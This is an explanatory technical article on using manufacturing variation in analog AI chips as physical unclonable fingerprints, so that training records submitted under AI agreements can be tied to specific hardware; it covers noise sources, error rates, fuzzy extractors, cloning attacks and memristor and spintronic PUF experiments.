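# Manufacturing variation in analog AI chips as a fingerprint for tying training records to hardware

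## Why identical analog chips differ, and why that matters for checking AI training

An analog AI chip computes with physical quantities, such as electric current or the strength of a beam of light, while a digital chip computes with ones and zeros. Analog chips are attractive because they can save energy. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, which an analog circuit can do in one physical step. But analog chips are less exact, because no factory makes two components quite alike and the differences affect the results. Two chips built from the same design therefore compute slightly different things, so nobody can exactly repeat one chip's training run on the other.

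The same differences can serve as a fingerprint, and security engineers have used them to tell chips apart since the early 2000s, under the name physical unclonable function (PUF). A newer idea is that such a fingerprint might also show where a training record came from. A training record consists of the logged data, settings, intermediate weights and measured outputs that a developer presents as documentation of a training run. If companies or states ever agree to limit AI training, someone will have to check these records, and knowing which hardware produced them would help.

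### Multiplying with currents and with light

The usual analog multiplier is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a programmable resistor wherever a row crosses a column. Often the resistor is a memristor, a two-terminal component whose resistance an electrical pulse can set and which then stays set. Each one stores a weight of the network as its conductance, the inverse of its resistance. To multiply, as *RACE-AIMC* (2026) explains, the chip applies a voltage to every row and reads a current from every column. By Ohm's law, the current through one resistor is its conductance times the voltage. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents that meet in one column add up. With G_ij for the conductance at row i and column j, the current in column j is

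I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + …

so the column currents are the conductance matrix applied to the input voltages. The number that finally leaves the chip also depends on the converters and other circuits around the grid, which have flaws of their own. A fingerprint read at the output mixes all of these together.

A photonic chip does the same with light. *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training* describes its building block, the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, which has two 50-50 beam splitters and two phase shifters. The first splitter sends the light down two paths, a phase shifter delays one path relative to the other, and the second splitter recombines them. The phase difference determines how much light leaves by each exit. One block multiplies a pair of light signals by a 2 by 2 matrix, and a mesh of blocks can multiply by larger matrices. Fabrication errors leave the phase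 shifters with unknown starting phases, the optical counterpart of a resistor whose resistance is off target.

### Four effects that pass for noise

People who work on analog hardware often call any departure from the intended value "noise". The word covers at least four different things, and only one of them can identify a chip. A 2 by 2 crossbar with invented figures shows why.

The intended conductances are 50 and 20 microsiemens in the first row and 30 and 40 microsiemens in the second. The input voltages are 0.2 volts for the first row and 0.1 volts for the second. Column 1 should output 50 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 13.0 microamperes, and column 2 should output 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 8.0 microamperes.

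| | Column 1 (µA) | Column 2 (µA) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Chip A, typical | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Chip B, typical | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| Chip A, read a second time | 13.27 | 7.92 |
| Chip A, rewritten with the same weights | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| Chip A, after all conductances fall by 4% | 12.8 | 7.6 |

**Device-to-device variation** is the fixed difference that manufacturing leaves between nominally identical components. Averaged over many writes, the four resistors on chip A settle at 52, 19, 29 and 41 microsiemens, while those on chip B settle at 48, 21, 31 and 39. This variation accounts for the second and third rows of the table. Its causes are small. In transistors, they include lithography errors, rough edges and the chance placement of the dopant atoms that set a transistor's behaviour (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026, *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and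 Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*). In many memristors, the current runs through a thin filament of missing oxygen atoms, and defects and uneven surfaces from the factory make its position and thickness different in every device (Zhong, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security*).

**Read noise** is the random difference between repeated readings of an untouched component. Chip A gives 13.3 on one reading and 13.27 on the next. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) attributes this to thermal and flicker noise in the conductances. Averaging many readings reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. In phase-change memory, another kind of programmable resistor, measurements in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) show more read noise when the circuit reads a high conductance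 over a short time.

**Cycle-to-cycle variation** is the difference in where one component ends up each time the chip rewrites it, and it is harder to average away. If chip A is erased and the same four weights are written again, its resistors may land at 51, 20, 30 and 41. Column 2 then reads 8.1, the typical value for chip B. More readings will not help because the resistances themselves have changed; only many rewrites would recover the average. *Adapting magnetoresistive memory devices for accurate and on-chip-training-free in-memory computing* separates this effect from the fixed one with a formula for magnetic memory. A single device's deviation in a given state follows a normal distribution N(μ_D, σ_C²), where the mean μ_D is the device's static shift and the spread σ_C describes its variation from cycle to cycle. The means form the fingerprint, which is readable only if they differ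 between chips by more than the spread.

**Drift** is the slow change in a component's value after the chip sets it, without any rewriting. If every conductance on chip A falls by 4 percent, column 1 falls to 12.8, again close to chip B's value. The ratio between the two columns stays at about 1.68, against 1.57 for chip B, so a designer would do better to compare the columns with each other than with a fixed number. That comparison becomes less reliable the more the drift varies between components.

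Zhong and colleagues make the same distinction for security applications, where variation that helps one use harms another. A fingerprint needs differences between devices that stay stable over time, while a random number generator, which engineers also build from memristors, needs variation from cycle to cycle.

Researchers have long observed the fixed part of the variation on real chips. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), a study on the brain-inspired BrainScaleS-2 chip, uses the older name "fixed-pattern noise" and describes it as constant in time and distinct from the variability between trials. Calibration only partly reduced it. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014) reports that each Spikey chip had to be calibrated separately because every chip had its own pattern. Calibration presumably removes some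 of the fingerprint from a chip's outputs, but the resulting list of corrections is also specific to that chip.

*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports results from running one network ten times on each of five randomly chosen chips. For 90.3% of the test samples, every run gave the same label as the software version, so about one sample in ten came out differently at least once. This figure combines differences between chips with differences between runs, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining tenth would be useful as a fingerprint. It does suggest that a network's final labels make a poor fingerprint, because a robust network is built to hide these small deviations, which show up more in the raw currents.

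### Re-running a training record

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers a prover, who trains AI models under an agreed rule, and a verifier, who wants to know whether the prover followed it. The rule might cap the computing power of a training run or forbid certain data. Shavit assumes that the prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The prover hands over its settings and random seed, the training data in order, and snapshots of the weights saved during training. The prover could fake this record, but the starting weights, data and settings together very nearly determine the resulting weights, so a verifier who repeats the computation from a false record should get weights that differ from the saved ones.

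Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run. Shavit therefore takes over a shortcut from research on proof-of-learning, in which the verifier re-runs only some segments. It picks two neighbouring snapshots, W_i and W_(i+k), that lie k training steps apart. It starts from the first, trains on the recorded data for those k steps, and arrives at its own result W′_(i+k). The segment passes if

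‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε,

that is, if the distance between the recorded weights and the recomputed ones stays below a small tolerance ε. A similar proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) places the re-run in a data centre that both sides trust, and expects it to verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's architecture and its data.

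Much depends on ε. Shavit expected hardware noise to make even two honest repetitions gradually diverge. Later measurements on digital chips are more favorable to the verifier. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on different physical cards of the same Nvidia type and got bit-identical outputs when the software, number format and batch size also matched. The exceptions came from a few routines that add up partial results in whatever order they arrive. Those tests covered inference, the use of a finished model. For the matrix multiplications that training also relies on, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, reproduced the results of Nvidia chips bit for bit on an ordinary processor, and needed to know only which model of chip had done the work. Whole training runs can be repeatable too. *Verifying International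 Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure.

Digital chips of different models round differently. Badash and colleagues give a short sum that comes to 0 on Nvidia's L40S and to 0.0020 on its A100. A verifier can therefore use a digital output to identify the model of chip that produced it, but not the individual chip, because all working cards of one model give the same result. That agreement also lets the verifier reproduce the result exactly on another card of the same model.

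On analog hardware the position is reversed. Take the two crossbars again and let training make one step. Suppose the wanted current in column 1 is 13.0, and the training rule shifts each conductance in that column against the error:

ΔG_i1 = −η (I_1 − 13.0) V_i,

where η is a small positive step size. Chip A reads 13.3, so the rule lowers both conductances. Chip B, with the same intended weights and the same input, reads 12.7, and the rule raises them. The next step begins from weights that have already moved in opposite directions, and everyone has been honest. Training in which the analog components themselves take part at each step, as here, goes by the name of in-situ training. Chip A would not repeat its own run exactly either, since every update is a fresh write and every reading has its noise, though it should come closer than chip B does.

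The effect is large enough to matter in more realistic circuits. In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026), researchers copied weights trained in software into circuits with random mismatch between the transistors. At a mismatch of 1.3 millivolts, the copied network kept a test accuracy of 93.3%. At 5 millivolts, which represents smaller transistors, the median accuracy over ten random draws was 76.7%, and the worst was 53%. Retraining the four worst circuits in situ raised their accuracy from 53–63% to 88–96%, in effect by adapting the weights to each circuit's defects. Such weights do not transfer well to another chip, which *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training* treats as the main drawback of in-situ training for photonic meshes as well. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) calls this regime "mortal computation" because the learned solution does not outlive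 the hardware it was trained on.

If a verifier widens the tolerance ε enough for an honest re-run on chip B to pass, any forgery smaller than the difference between the two chips will also pass. The verifier could instead do the re-run on chip A, but would then have to be sure that the chip being tested is chip A.

### Physical unclonable functions

A PUF is a physical object whose response (output) to a challenge (input) depends on its own uncontrolled manufacturing differences. In the toy crossbar, the challenge can be the pair of voltages, and the response can be two bits, one per column, each 1 if the column current is above the design value and 0 if it is below. Chip A gives 10 and chip B gives 01. The rewrite in the table changes chip A's response from 10 to 11, and the drift changes it from 10 to 00, an error of one bit in each case. Practical designs use many more bits and need a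 way to tolerate errors.

Identifying a chip by its manufacturing variation requires enrolment, the first trusted measurement of the chip. Someone the verifier trusts must apply challenges to the genuine chip and store its responses for later comparison. A chip that was never enrolled can still give stable responses, but the verifier can't use them to identify it because there is no record to match them against.

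The idea was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first with optics and then with electronics. Pappu's 2001 doctoral thesis, *Physical one-way functions*, used small blocks of clear epoxy with glass spheres scattered through them. Laser light passing through a block produces a speckled pattern that depends on where the spheres sit. Changing the angle of the beam changes the pattern, so the angle is the challenge and the pattern is the response. In *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (November 2002), Gassend, Clarke and colleagues showed that ordinary chips could serve the same purpose. Signals take slightly different times to cross chips made from identical masks (the stencils that define a circuit), and the random part of that variation can reach 5% or more. Their definition requires that the device be quick to evaluate, and that an attacker who has had it for a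 while and made a feasible number of measurements still learn almost nothing about its response to a randomly chosen new challenge. They called such a device a physical random function but coined the abbreviation PUF, for physical unclonable function, partly because it is easier to pronounce.

Later writers divide PUFs by the number of challenges they accept. A weak PUF accepts few, sometimes only one, and is usually used to produce a fixed cryptographic key. The standard example is ordinary computer memory. When the power comes on, each cell settles to 0 or 1 according to tiny mismatches in its transistors, and the pattern is largely the same every time. A strong PUF accepts so many challenges that no attacker could list all the responses, and the verifier can use it for direct authentication. Gassend and colleagues had this second use in mind. In their scheme, the verifier secretly stores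 challenges and responses at enrolment, later sends one challenge and checks the answer, and never uses that pair again, because an eavesdropper may have seen it. "Weak" and "strong" refer only to the number of challenges, so a weak PUF with a well-protected key can be more secure than a strong one.

### From naming a chip to vouching for a record

Using the fingerprint to check AI training raises three questions. The first is whether it identifies the chip, given that read noise, rewriting and drift all blur it. The second is whether it ties the training record to the chip, since a genuine chip can answer a challenge correctly while its owner presents a record from somewhere else. The third is whether it lasts. Zhong and colleagues require the differences behind a PUF to stay stable once manufacturing is complete. The usual way to ensure this is to leave the components alone, but in-situ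 training rewrites them repeatedly.

Most existing research bears on the first of these, and on small hardware. The survey by Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi is typical in focusing on sensors, wearables, vehicles and other cheap connected devices, where the aim is to recognise a device without storing a secret key in it. Even its discussion of AI models is mainly about tampering with a finished model on such a device. On analog hardware, *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) finds that the security implications of device variability, noise and retention remain underexplored, and that materials scientists rarely analyse attacks. Using an analog fingerprint to authenticate a training run is newer still and largely untested.

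## How a noisy measurement becomes a reliable identity

A chip rarely produces exactly the same bits twice for the same challenge, so a verifier has to accept responses with some wrong bits. The limit must be high enough for the right chip to pass but low enough for other chips to fail. When the response serves as a cryptographic key, even one wrong bit makes the key useless. The device must then correct every error before using the key, and the correction sacrifices some of the key's secrecy.

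### Four properties that can come apart

A good fingerprint has four properties:

- **Uniqueness**: different chips of the same design give clearly different responses to the same challenge.
- **Reliability**: one chip gives nearly the same response each time it gets the same challenge.
- **Unpredictability**: someone without the chip cannot guess its response to a new challenge better than chance, even after seeing many other responses.
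- **Unclonability**: nobody can make a second object that gives the same responses. For Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, "nobody" includes the original manufacturer.

A serial number printed on the case is unique and reliable, but anyone can print the same number on another case. A random number generator's output is unpredictable and differs from that of any other generator, but it also changes every time the same generator runs, so there is no stable value to enrol.

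Chips can also give stable measurements that are too similar from one chip to another. Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint*, measured the starting phases of the 72 interferometers on each of two processors with the same design. Within each chip, the phases looked random and covered the whole circle. But corresponding interferometers on the two chips differed by only 0.53 radians on average, compared with 1.57 for unrelated chips. The design and manufacturing process had given both chips a common phase profile, so someone who owns one chip can infer a good deal about the other's phases.

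An attacker may be able to predict a chip's responses even if nobody could physically copy the chip. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race along paths that cross or stay apart depending on the challenge, and the response bit records which signal arrives first. No factory can reproduce the delays on purpose, but they add up along the path, so an attacker who has seen enough responses can often calculate the rest.

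### Distances and error rates

Uniqueness and reliability are the easiest of the four to measure. Let r_i be the n-bit response of chip i, and let HD (the Hamming distance) be the number of positions in which two strings differ. For N chips, the between-chip distance is the average over all pairs:

D_between = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ_(i<j) HD(r_i, r_j) / n

For one chip that answers the same challenge M more times after enrolment, with responses r_i^(1) to r_i^(M), the within-chip distance is

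D_within = (1/M) × Σ_m HD(r_i, r_i^(m)) / n

The ideal between-chip distance is 50%, not 100%, because a chip that always gave the opposite bits to another chip's would be as easy to predict as one that always gave the same bits.

Averages are not enough to tell chips apart, since individual distances scatter around them. As *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (2024) explains, the verifier therefore sets a threshold and treats two responses as coming from the same chip if their distance is below it. A false rejection is a genuine chip that fails, and a false acceptance is a different chip that passes. Let t be the largest number of wrong bits that the verifier accepts, and let p_b and p_w be the probabilities that a given bit differs between chips and within one chip. If the bits are independent, both error rates follow from the binomial distribution, as in *Authentication of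 optical physical unclonable functions based on single-pixel detection* (2021):

FAR(t) = Σ_(j=0…t) C(n, j) p_b^j (1 − p_b)^(n−j)

FRR(t) = 1 − Σ_(j=0…t) C(n, j) p_w^j (1 − p_w)^(n−j)

Here FAR is the false acceptance rate, FRR is the false rejection rate, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of n. Raising the threshold t lowers FRR and raises FAR. The value at which they meet is the equal error rate. Because t is a whole number, they may never meet exactly, so *Set-based Obfuscation for Strong PUFs against Machine Learning Attacks* (2018) uses the t that minimizes the larger of the two. In *Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions* (2025), Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues treat an equal error rate below 10⁻⁶ as adequate and one below 10⁻⁹ as excellent.

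### A 256-bit example

*Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape* (Park and Kim, 2026) reports a measured within-chip distance of 0.79% and a between-chip distance of 49.91% for 128-bit responses from ten separately configured instances of a memristor crossbar. Suppose a chip with the same error rate gives a response of 256 independent bits.

A different chip then differs from the enrolled response in 256 × 0.5 = 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8. The right chip differs in 256 × 0.0079, or about 2 bits, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A threshold of 40 lies 11 standard deviations below the first average and 27 above the second. The formulas give

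FAR(40) ≈ 1 × 10⁻³⁰ and FRR(40) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

The equal error rate is about 10⁻³³, at a threshold of 36. No experiment could confirm a rate that low. Ten instances form only 45 pairs, so the estimate depends on the formula and its assumption that the bits are independent. Studies based on measurements often calculate some of their error rates this way too. *Secure Authentication in Wireless IoT* (Lehn, Ahr and Schotten, 2026) measured false rejections on six microcontrollers but calculated false acceptances from the binomial model.

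Lehn and colleagues also show how to choose the threshold. They set maximum rates for false acceptances and false rejections, which determine the lowest and highest usable thresholds. They recommend the lowest because a rejected chip can be retested with a fresh challenge, while a false acceptance defeats the purpose of the test. Lengthening the response from 64 to 2,048 bits widened the usable range by about 28 percentage points. Taking a majority vote over 20 readings and using their strongest error correction each added only about 6 points. If the response is shorter than about 20 bits, no threshold can keep false acceptances under one in a million, because a random string matches the whole response too often.

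The error rate also has to stay low outside the laboratory. *Investigating the Impact of Low-Rate Error-Correction Codes* (Yavuz, Naroska and colleagues, 2026) lists one published design whose reliability ranged from 98.5% down to 68.3% as the supply voltage varied. At 68.3%, a 256-bit response would have about 81 wrong bits, and a threshold of 40 wrong bits would reject the genuine chip almost every time. Ageing can raise the error rate further.

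### What bias and correlation do

If each bit tends toward the same value on every chip, different chips agree on more bits. *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (2016) reports a real design in which a bit differed between two chips only 29.7% of the time. At that rate, another chip in the 256-bit example differs in about 76 bits instead of 128, and the false acceptance rate at a threshold of 40 rises from 10⁻³⁰ to about 10⁻⁷.

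Correlation between bits is harder to notice because it can leave the average distance between chips unchanged. Suppose the 256 bits come in 32 groups of eight, and all eight bits in a group always have the same value. Another chip still differs in 128 bits on average, or 50%, but the standard deviation grows from 8 bits to 22.6. The response now protects about as well as one of 32 bits. Another chip passes if at most 5 of the 32 groups differ, which has a probability of about 1 in 18,000.

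Much weaker links also matter when there are many bits. If the differences at any two positions have an average correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the distance is

σ = √(n p_b (1 − p_b) (1 + (n − 1) ρ)).

For n = 256, a correlation of 0.027 is enough to produce the standard deviation of 22.6 in the grouped example. Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how many independent bits would produce an observed spread. For the two photonic processors, Arnal Martínez and colleagues report an average distance of 44.4% and a standard deviation of 11% for 26-bit responses, which is the spread expected from about 0.444 × 0.556 / 0.11² ≈ 20 independent bits. This estimate is rough because the spread comes from many challenges on a single pair of chips.

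### Entropy, and why length is a poor substitute

For a secret key, the relevant measure is how easily an attacker could guess it. The best strategy is to try the most likely value first, so Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, use min-entropy, which depends only on that value:

H_∞(W) = −log₂ (max_w Pr[W = w]).

A response W of 256 fair and independent bits has a min-entropy of 256 bits. If the bits are still independent but each is 1 with a probability of 0.6, the min-entropy falls to about 189 bits. In the example with groups of eight, it is 32 bits.

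Processing can make a response longer without adding entropy. Sarantoglou and colleagues derive their keys from the weights of a small signal-processing filter. They project the weights onto 5,000 values, convert these to bits and pick 256 of the bits. The projection balances ones and zeros, but the 256 bits cannot contain more entropy than the weights. In *DUFT*, Imam, Zafar and Munir (2026) instead estimate the min-entropy per bit of their memory chips first, subtract what the published error-correction data reveals, and then decide how many raw bits to read to get 128 secret bits.

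Statistical randomness tests cannot replace such an estimate. Park and Kim report that their responses passed ten tests from the suite published by NIST, the US standards institute. These tests check a string of bits for visible defects, such as too many ones or repeating patterns. A response that passes may still be easy to guess. If a chip had only 20 bits of real variation and a known hash function stretched them to 256 bits, the output would pass any such test, yet an attacker would need at most about a million guesses. Park and Kim also tried to predict outputs with a neural network, but they tested the array's encryption function, not its PUF responses.

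### Turning a noisy response into an exact key

A fuzzy extractor produces the same key from slightly different readings. Dodis and colleagues build one from an error-correcting code, which is a set of n-bit strings (codewords) that differ from one another in enough places that a codeword with up to t wrong bits is still closer to the original than to any other codeword. A code with 2^k codewords has n − k bits of redundancy. The method, called the code-offset construction, has two stages.

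During enrolment, the device measures its response w and picks a random codeword c. It stores the offset s = w ⊕ c, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It then hashes w with a random seed to produce the key. The offset and the seed are the helper data, which anyone may read. The device stores neither w nor the key.

**Reconstruction.** The device measures a new response w′ and computes w′ ⊕ s. The result is the codeword c with errors in exactly the places where w′ differs from w. If there are at most t errors, the decoder finds c. The device then computes c ⊕ s, which is the original w, and hashes it into the same key as before.

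A simple error-correcting code has two codewords, 00000 and 11111, and corrects up to two wrong bits. Suppose the enrolled response is 10110 and the randomly chosen codeword is 11111. The offset is the XOR of the two, 01001. Later the chip returns 10010, which has one wrong bit. XORing this with the offset gives 11011, and the nearest codeword is 11111. XORing that codeword with the offset recovers the enrolled response, 10110.

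The example also shows what the helper data gives away. Anyone who reads the offset 01001 knows that the response was either 01001 or 10110. Five secret bits have become one. In general, the offset can cost up to n − k bits of entropy, four in this case. If the response had a min-entropy of m, the length of the key that Dodis and colleagues can guarantee is

ℓ = m − (n − k) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2,

where ε measures how far the key may be from perfectly random.

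More errors require a stronger code, which has more redundancy. The table shows this for a 255-bit response and BCH codes, a standard family, when reconstruction may fail at most once in a million attempts. The last two columns give the entropy that remains before hashing, first for an ideal response and then for one with 0.8 bits of min-entropy per bit.

| Bit error rate | Average wrong bits | Errors the code corrects | Bits given away (n − k) | Left, ideal response | Left, 0.8 per bit |
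|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79% | 2.0 | 12 | 92 | 163 | 112 |
| 3% | 7.7 | 25 | 164 | 91 | 40 |
| 6% | 15.3 | 42 | 208 | 47 | 0 |
| 10% | 25.5 | 55 | 234 | 21 | 0 |

A zero means security is no longer guaranteed, though an attacker may still have some work to do. This is why Maes, van der Leest and colleagues, in *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs*, base security on how unpredictable the response is relative to its length. *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions* (2026) likewise states that designers must estimate min-entropy from measurements of the actual device, because bias and correlations in the bits affect it.

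Hashing also shortens the guaranteed key. For ε = 2⁻⁸⁰, the value that Dodis and colleagues suggest, the formula subtracts another 158 bits, so even the first row of the table would yield only 5 bits. Designers can avoid this loss by using an ordinary cryptographic hash function, but then the key's security depends on the assumption that nobody can break the function.

Direct comparison with a threshold handles noise far better than key generation does. At an error rate of 10%, the 256-bit test with a threshold of 40 rejects the right chip about once in 560 attempts, and its false acceptance rate does not change. A key made at the same error rate would have at most 21 secret bits, or about two million possibilities. Direct comparison does better because the verifier keeps the enrolled responses private and publishes no helper data. This is a reason to prefer it for a noisy analog chip when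 the verifier can store those responses safely.

### The security cost of correcting many errors

The October 2026 study by Yavuz and colleagues examines low-rate codes, in which redundancy makes up a large share of each codeword. Designers like these codes because they leave spare capacity to correct errors caused by temperature changes and ageing. In the modelled system, the device stores parity bits computed from its response, and the corrected response is the key. Each parity bit gives a linear equation in the response bits. If the response has K bits and the matrix A produces the parity bits, then 2^(K − rank(A)) responses fit the stored data, where rank(A) is the number of independent equations.

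The researchers then modelled a cloning attack. The attacker has copied the victim's circuit design, challenge and parity bits. They load the design onto another configurable chip of the same family, which gives a different response, and use the victim's parity bits to "correct" that response into the victim's key.

| Code rate | Response bits | Parity bits | Responses that fit | Highest cloning success |
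|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 288 | 288 | 32 | 62.98% |
| 1/2 | 384 | 384 | 16 | 61.82% |
| 1/2 | 432 | 432 | 256 | 62.87% |
| 2/3 | 384 | 192 | 2¹⁹² | 2.08 × 10⁻⁸% |
| 3/4 | 432 | 144 | 2²⁸⁹ | 4.38 × 10⁻²¹% |

The attack works because the responses of two chips with this PUF differ in only about 41% of their bits, and at 10 °C the 288-bit code could always correct 104 errors, or 36% of the bits. At 50 °C the code could correct fewer errors, and the attack's success rate fell to 3.4%.

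These rates come from a statistical model based on measurements of 110 chips, and nobody has yet carried out the attack on hardware. The rates are probably too high. The decoder uses repeated readings to estimate how certain each bit is, and the model gives bits that differ between two chips the same low certainty as bits that flip on a single chip. On real chips, many of the differing bits would be stable on both, so the decoder would treat them as certain and correct fewer of them. In a test where all bits looked fully certain, the number of errors that the 288-bit code could always correct fell from 104 to 29.

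The count of matching responses is the more serious finding, and it does not depend on that assumption. In a second scenario, an attacker without a similar chip feeds random guesses to the decoder and, in the model, has almost no chance of success. But such an attacker could skip the decoder, solve the linear equations and try all 32 remaining keys. The codes with rates of 2/3 and 3/4 prevent this, and in the model they also restored every response between 0 and 50 °C. The low-rate codes' extra redundancy was therefore unnecessary under those conditions, and would help only if the chip later became much less reliable.

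## Fingerprints from memristor arrays

A memristor crossbar could serve as both an AI processor and its own fingerprint, and laboratories have measured PUF error rates below 1% on such arrays. But in most of these experiments the cells did not hold neural network weights, and programming weights accurately removes much of the variation that produces the fingerprint.

### How a filament forms and breaks

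Many memristors consist of a thin insulating oxide between two metal electrodes. In the cells that Park and Kim built, the insulator is a layer of aluminium oxide about 1.5 nanometres thick, topped with oxygen-poor titanium oxide. A set operation applies a positive voltage to the top electrode, which pulls oxygen ions out of the aluminium oxide and into the titanium oxide. The empty sites they leave behind, called oxygen vacancies, join up into a conductive filament, and the cell switches to a low-resistance state. A reset operation uses the opposite voltage to drive oxygen back and break the filament, which returns the cell to a high-resistance state.

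When a filament breaks, some vacancies stay behind as partial conductive paths. Their number and arrangement differ slightly from one break to the next and determine how much current still gets through. So few vacancies remain that chance matters. Chuang, Degraeve and colleagues modelled hafnium-oxide cells in *A Cautionary Note When Looking for a Truly Reconfigurable Resistive RAM PUF* (2018). A reset could not reduce the vacancies at the filament's narrowest point below a minimum of roughly 16 to 22, depending on the cell, and a difference of two vacancies visibly shifted the resistance.

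The conductances in a programmed array combine device-to-device variation, which comes from oxide defects and the first formation of the filament, with cycle-to-cycle variation from the latest reset. Memristor PUFs usually read this combined pattern, which is stable until the array is rewritten. It can be an excellent fingerprint for that period, but a poor one after a rewrite changes the cycle-to-cycle part.

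### From currents to bits

The simplest readout in the review by Zhong and colleagues compares two neighbouring cells in the high-resistance state. The bit is 1 if the left cell conducts at least as well as the right one, and 0 otherwise. A change that affects both cells equally, such as a small rise in temperature, mostly cancels out, but each pair usually yields only one bit.

Comparing whole columns yields many more response bits. The challenge has one bit per row, and only rows with a 1 receive the read voltage. The currents from those rows add up in each column, and a comparator checks which of two columns carries more. Suppose the conductances in column A are 5, 2 and 4 microsiemens and those in column B are 3, 6 and 3. The challenge 101 selects the first and third rows, where the conductances add up to 9 in A and 6 in B. Column A carries more current, so the response bit is 1. The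 challenge 110 selects the first two rows, where the sums are 7 in A and 9 in B, so the bit is 0.

The number of possible challenges grows quickly with the size of the array. Zhong and colleagues describe a 12 by 12 array that allows about 1.64 million challenges, from 4,095 selections of rows and 400 pairings of column groups. But all the responses depend on the conductances of the same 144 cells, so they cannot be independent of one another.

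### Park and Kim's 32 by 32 array

Park and Kim chose their manufacturing steps to increase the differences between cells. They heated finished arrays in nitrogen for 10 minutes, at temperatures from 200°C to 350°C. The heat creates vacancies in advance, so the cells can switch without the risky first step of forming the filament with a high voltage. In an unheated array, the starting resistance averaged 432 kilohms, with a standard deviation between cells of 27 kilohms. In an array heated at 250°C, the average was 196 kilohms and the standard deviation was 57 kilohms, the largest at any temperature. All 1,024 cells in the 250°C array still worked after ten switching cycles. A few cells were prone to permanent breakdown when heated too little, and a few stuck in the low-resistance state when heated too much.

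Park and Kim read the grid as 8 rows and 128 columns by applying the same eight-bit challenge several times, so that every cell took part. The currents of the eight cells in each column add up. An amplifier turns the total into a voltage, and a three-bit converter assigns the voltage to one of eight levels. Only the last of the three bits goes into the response. Because this bit alternates between 0 and 1 from each level to the next, ones and zeros stay balanced even when most currents fall in the middle of the range. However, even slight noise can flip the bit when a current is near any of the seven boundaries between levels. Park and Kim assumed a converter whose range adapts to the array, which would remove any offset common to all columns.

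Each of the 256 possible challenges gives a 128-bit response. Across ten instances, 49.89% of the bits were ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. These responses are the source of the distances in the earlier 256-bit example, 49.91% between instances and 0.79% within one. The within-instance distance is an average over 100 repeated readings, or about one bit per response. The cell conductances varied by up to 0.6% between readings. In an emulated login protocol that used the measured error level and no error correction, 98.66% of 10,000 attempts succeeded.

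Park and Kim call the ten instances "independently configured array instances" and "array realizations", but do not say that they were ten chips. They could be ten arrays, one array rewritten ten times, or one array whose cells Park and Kim grouped in ten ways. Each instance had its own map of resistances, which fits ten arrays or ten rewrites better than regrouping. The instances cannot be separate parts of a single array, because one response uses all 1,024 cells.

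The two likelier readings have opposite implications for a training record. If there were ten arrays, the distance of 49.91% is evidence, from a small sample, that the method can tell chips apart. If there was one array, the same distance means that rewriting it makes it look like a different chip. That would help a designer replace a leaked key, but nearly all of the pattern would come from the last write rather than from manufacturing.

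The 0.79% figure is easier to interpret because it comes from reading the same cells repeatedly without rewriting them, so it measures read noise. Park and Kim's separate retention tests tracked the cells' resistance states rather than the response bits.

### A magnetic chip with hundreds of millions of challenges

*Experimental Realization of Physical Unclonable Function Chip Utilizing Spintronic Memories* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design that stores its pattern in a memory chip with 1,024 magnetic tunnel junctions. Each junction has a low resistance when its two magnetic layers point the same way and a high resistance when they point in opposite directions. The researchers put every junction into the same state, then applied a 0.9-volt pulse that flipped only about half of them. Which junctions flip depends partly on small manufacturing differences in their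 switching voltages. A final write-back step reads each junction and pushes it fully into whichever state it is closer to.

A challenge selects 16 of the 32 columns, and the response is one bit that records whether these columns carry more current than the other 16. There are 601 million ways to choose the 16 columns, which the paper rounds up to a billion. Swapping the selected and unselected columns reverses the bit, so about 300 million distinct challenges remain. The chip made no errors in 1,000 test responses between 235 and 375 kelvin (about −38°C to 102°C).

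The write-back step explains this reliability, but it also turns the pattern into ordinary stored data. Someone with write access could store the same high and low states in another chip, and the two chips would then differ only in the small spread of resistances within each state.

The evidence for uniqueness is also weaker than it seems from the average. Responses from five chips differed in 49.89% of their bits on average, but with a standard deviation of 12.62 percentage points. The standard deviation should be about 3.1 points for 256 independent bits, the key length that Zhang and colleagues give. One would expect the larger figure from only 16 independent bits, so either the bits are strongly correlated or the comparison used much shorter responses. Correlation would not be surprising, because every response depends on just 32 column totals.

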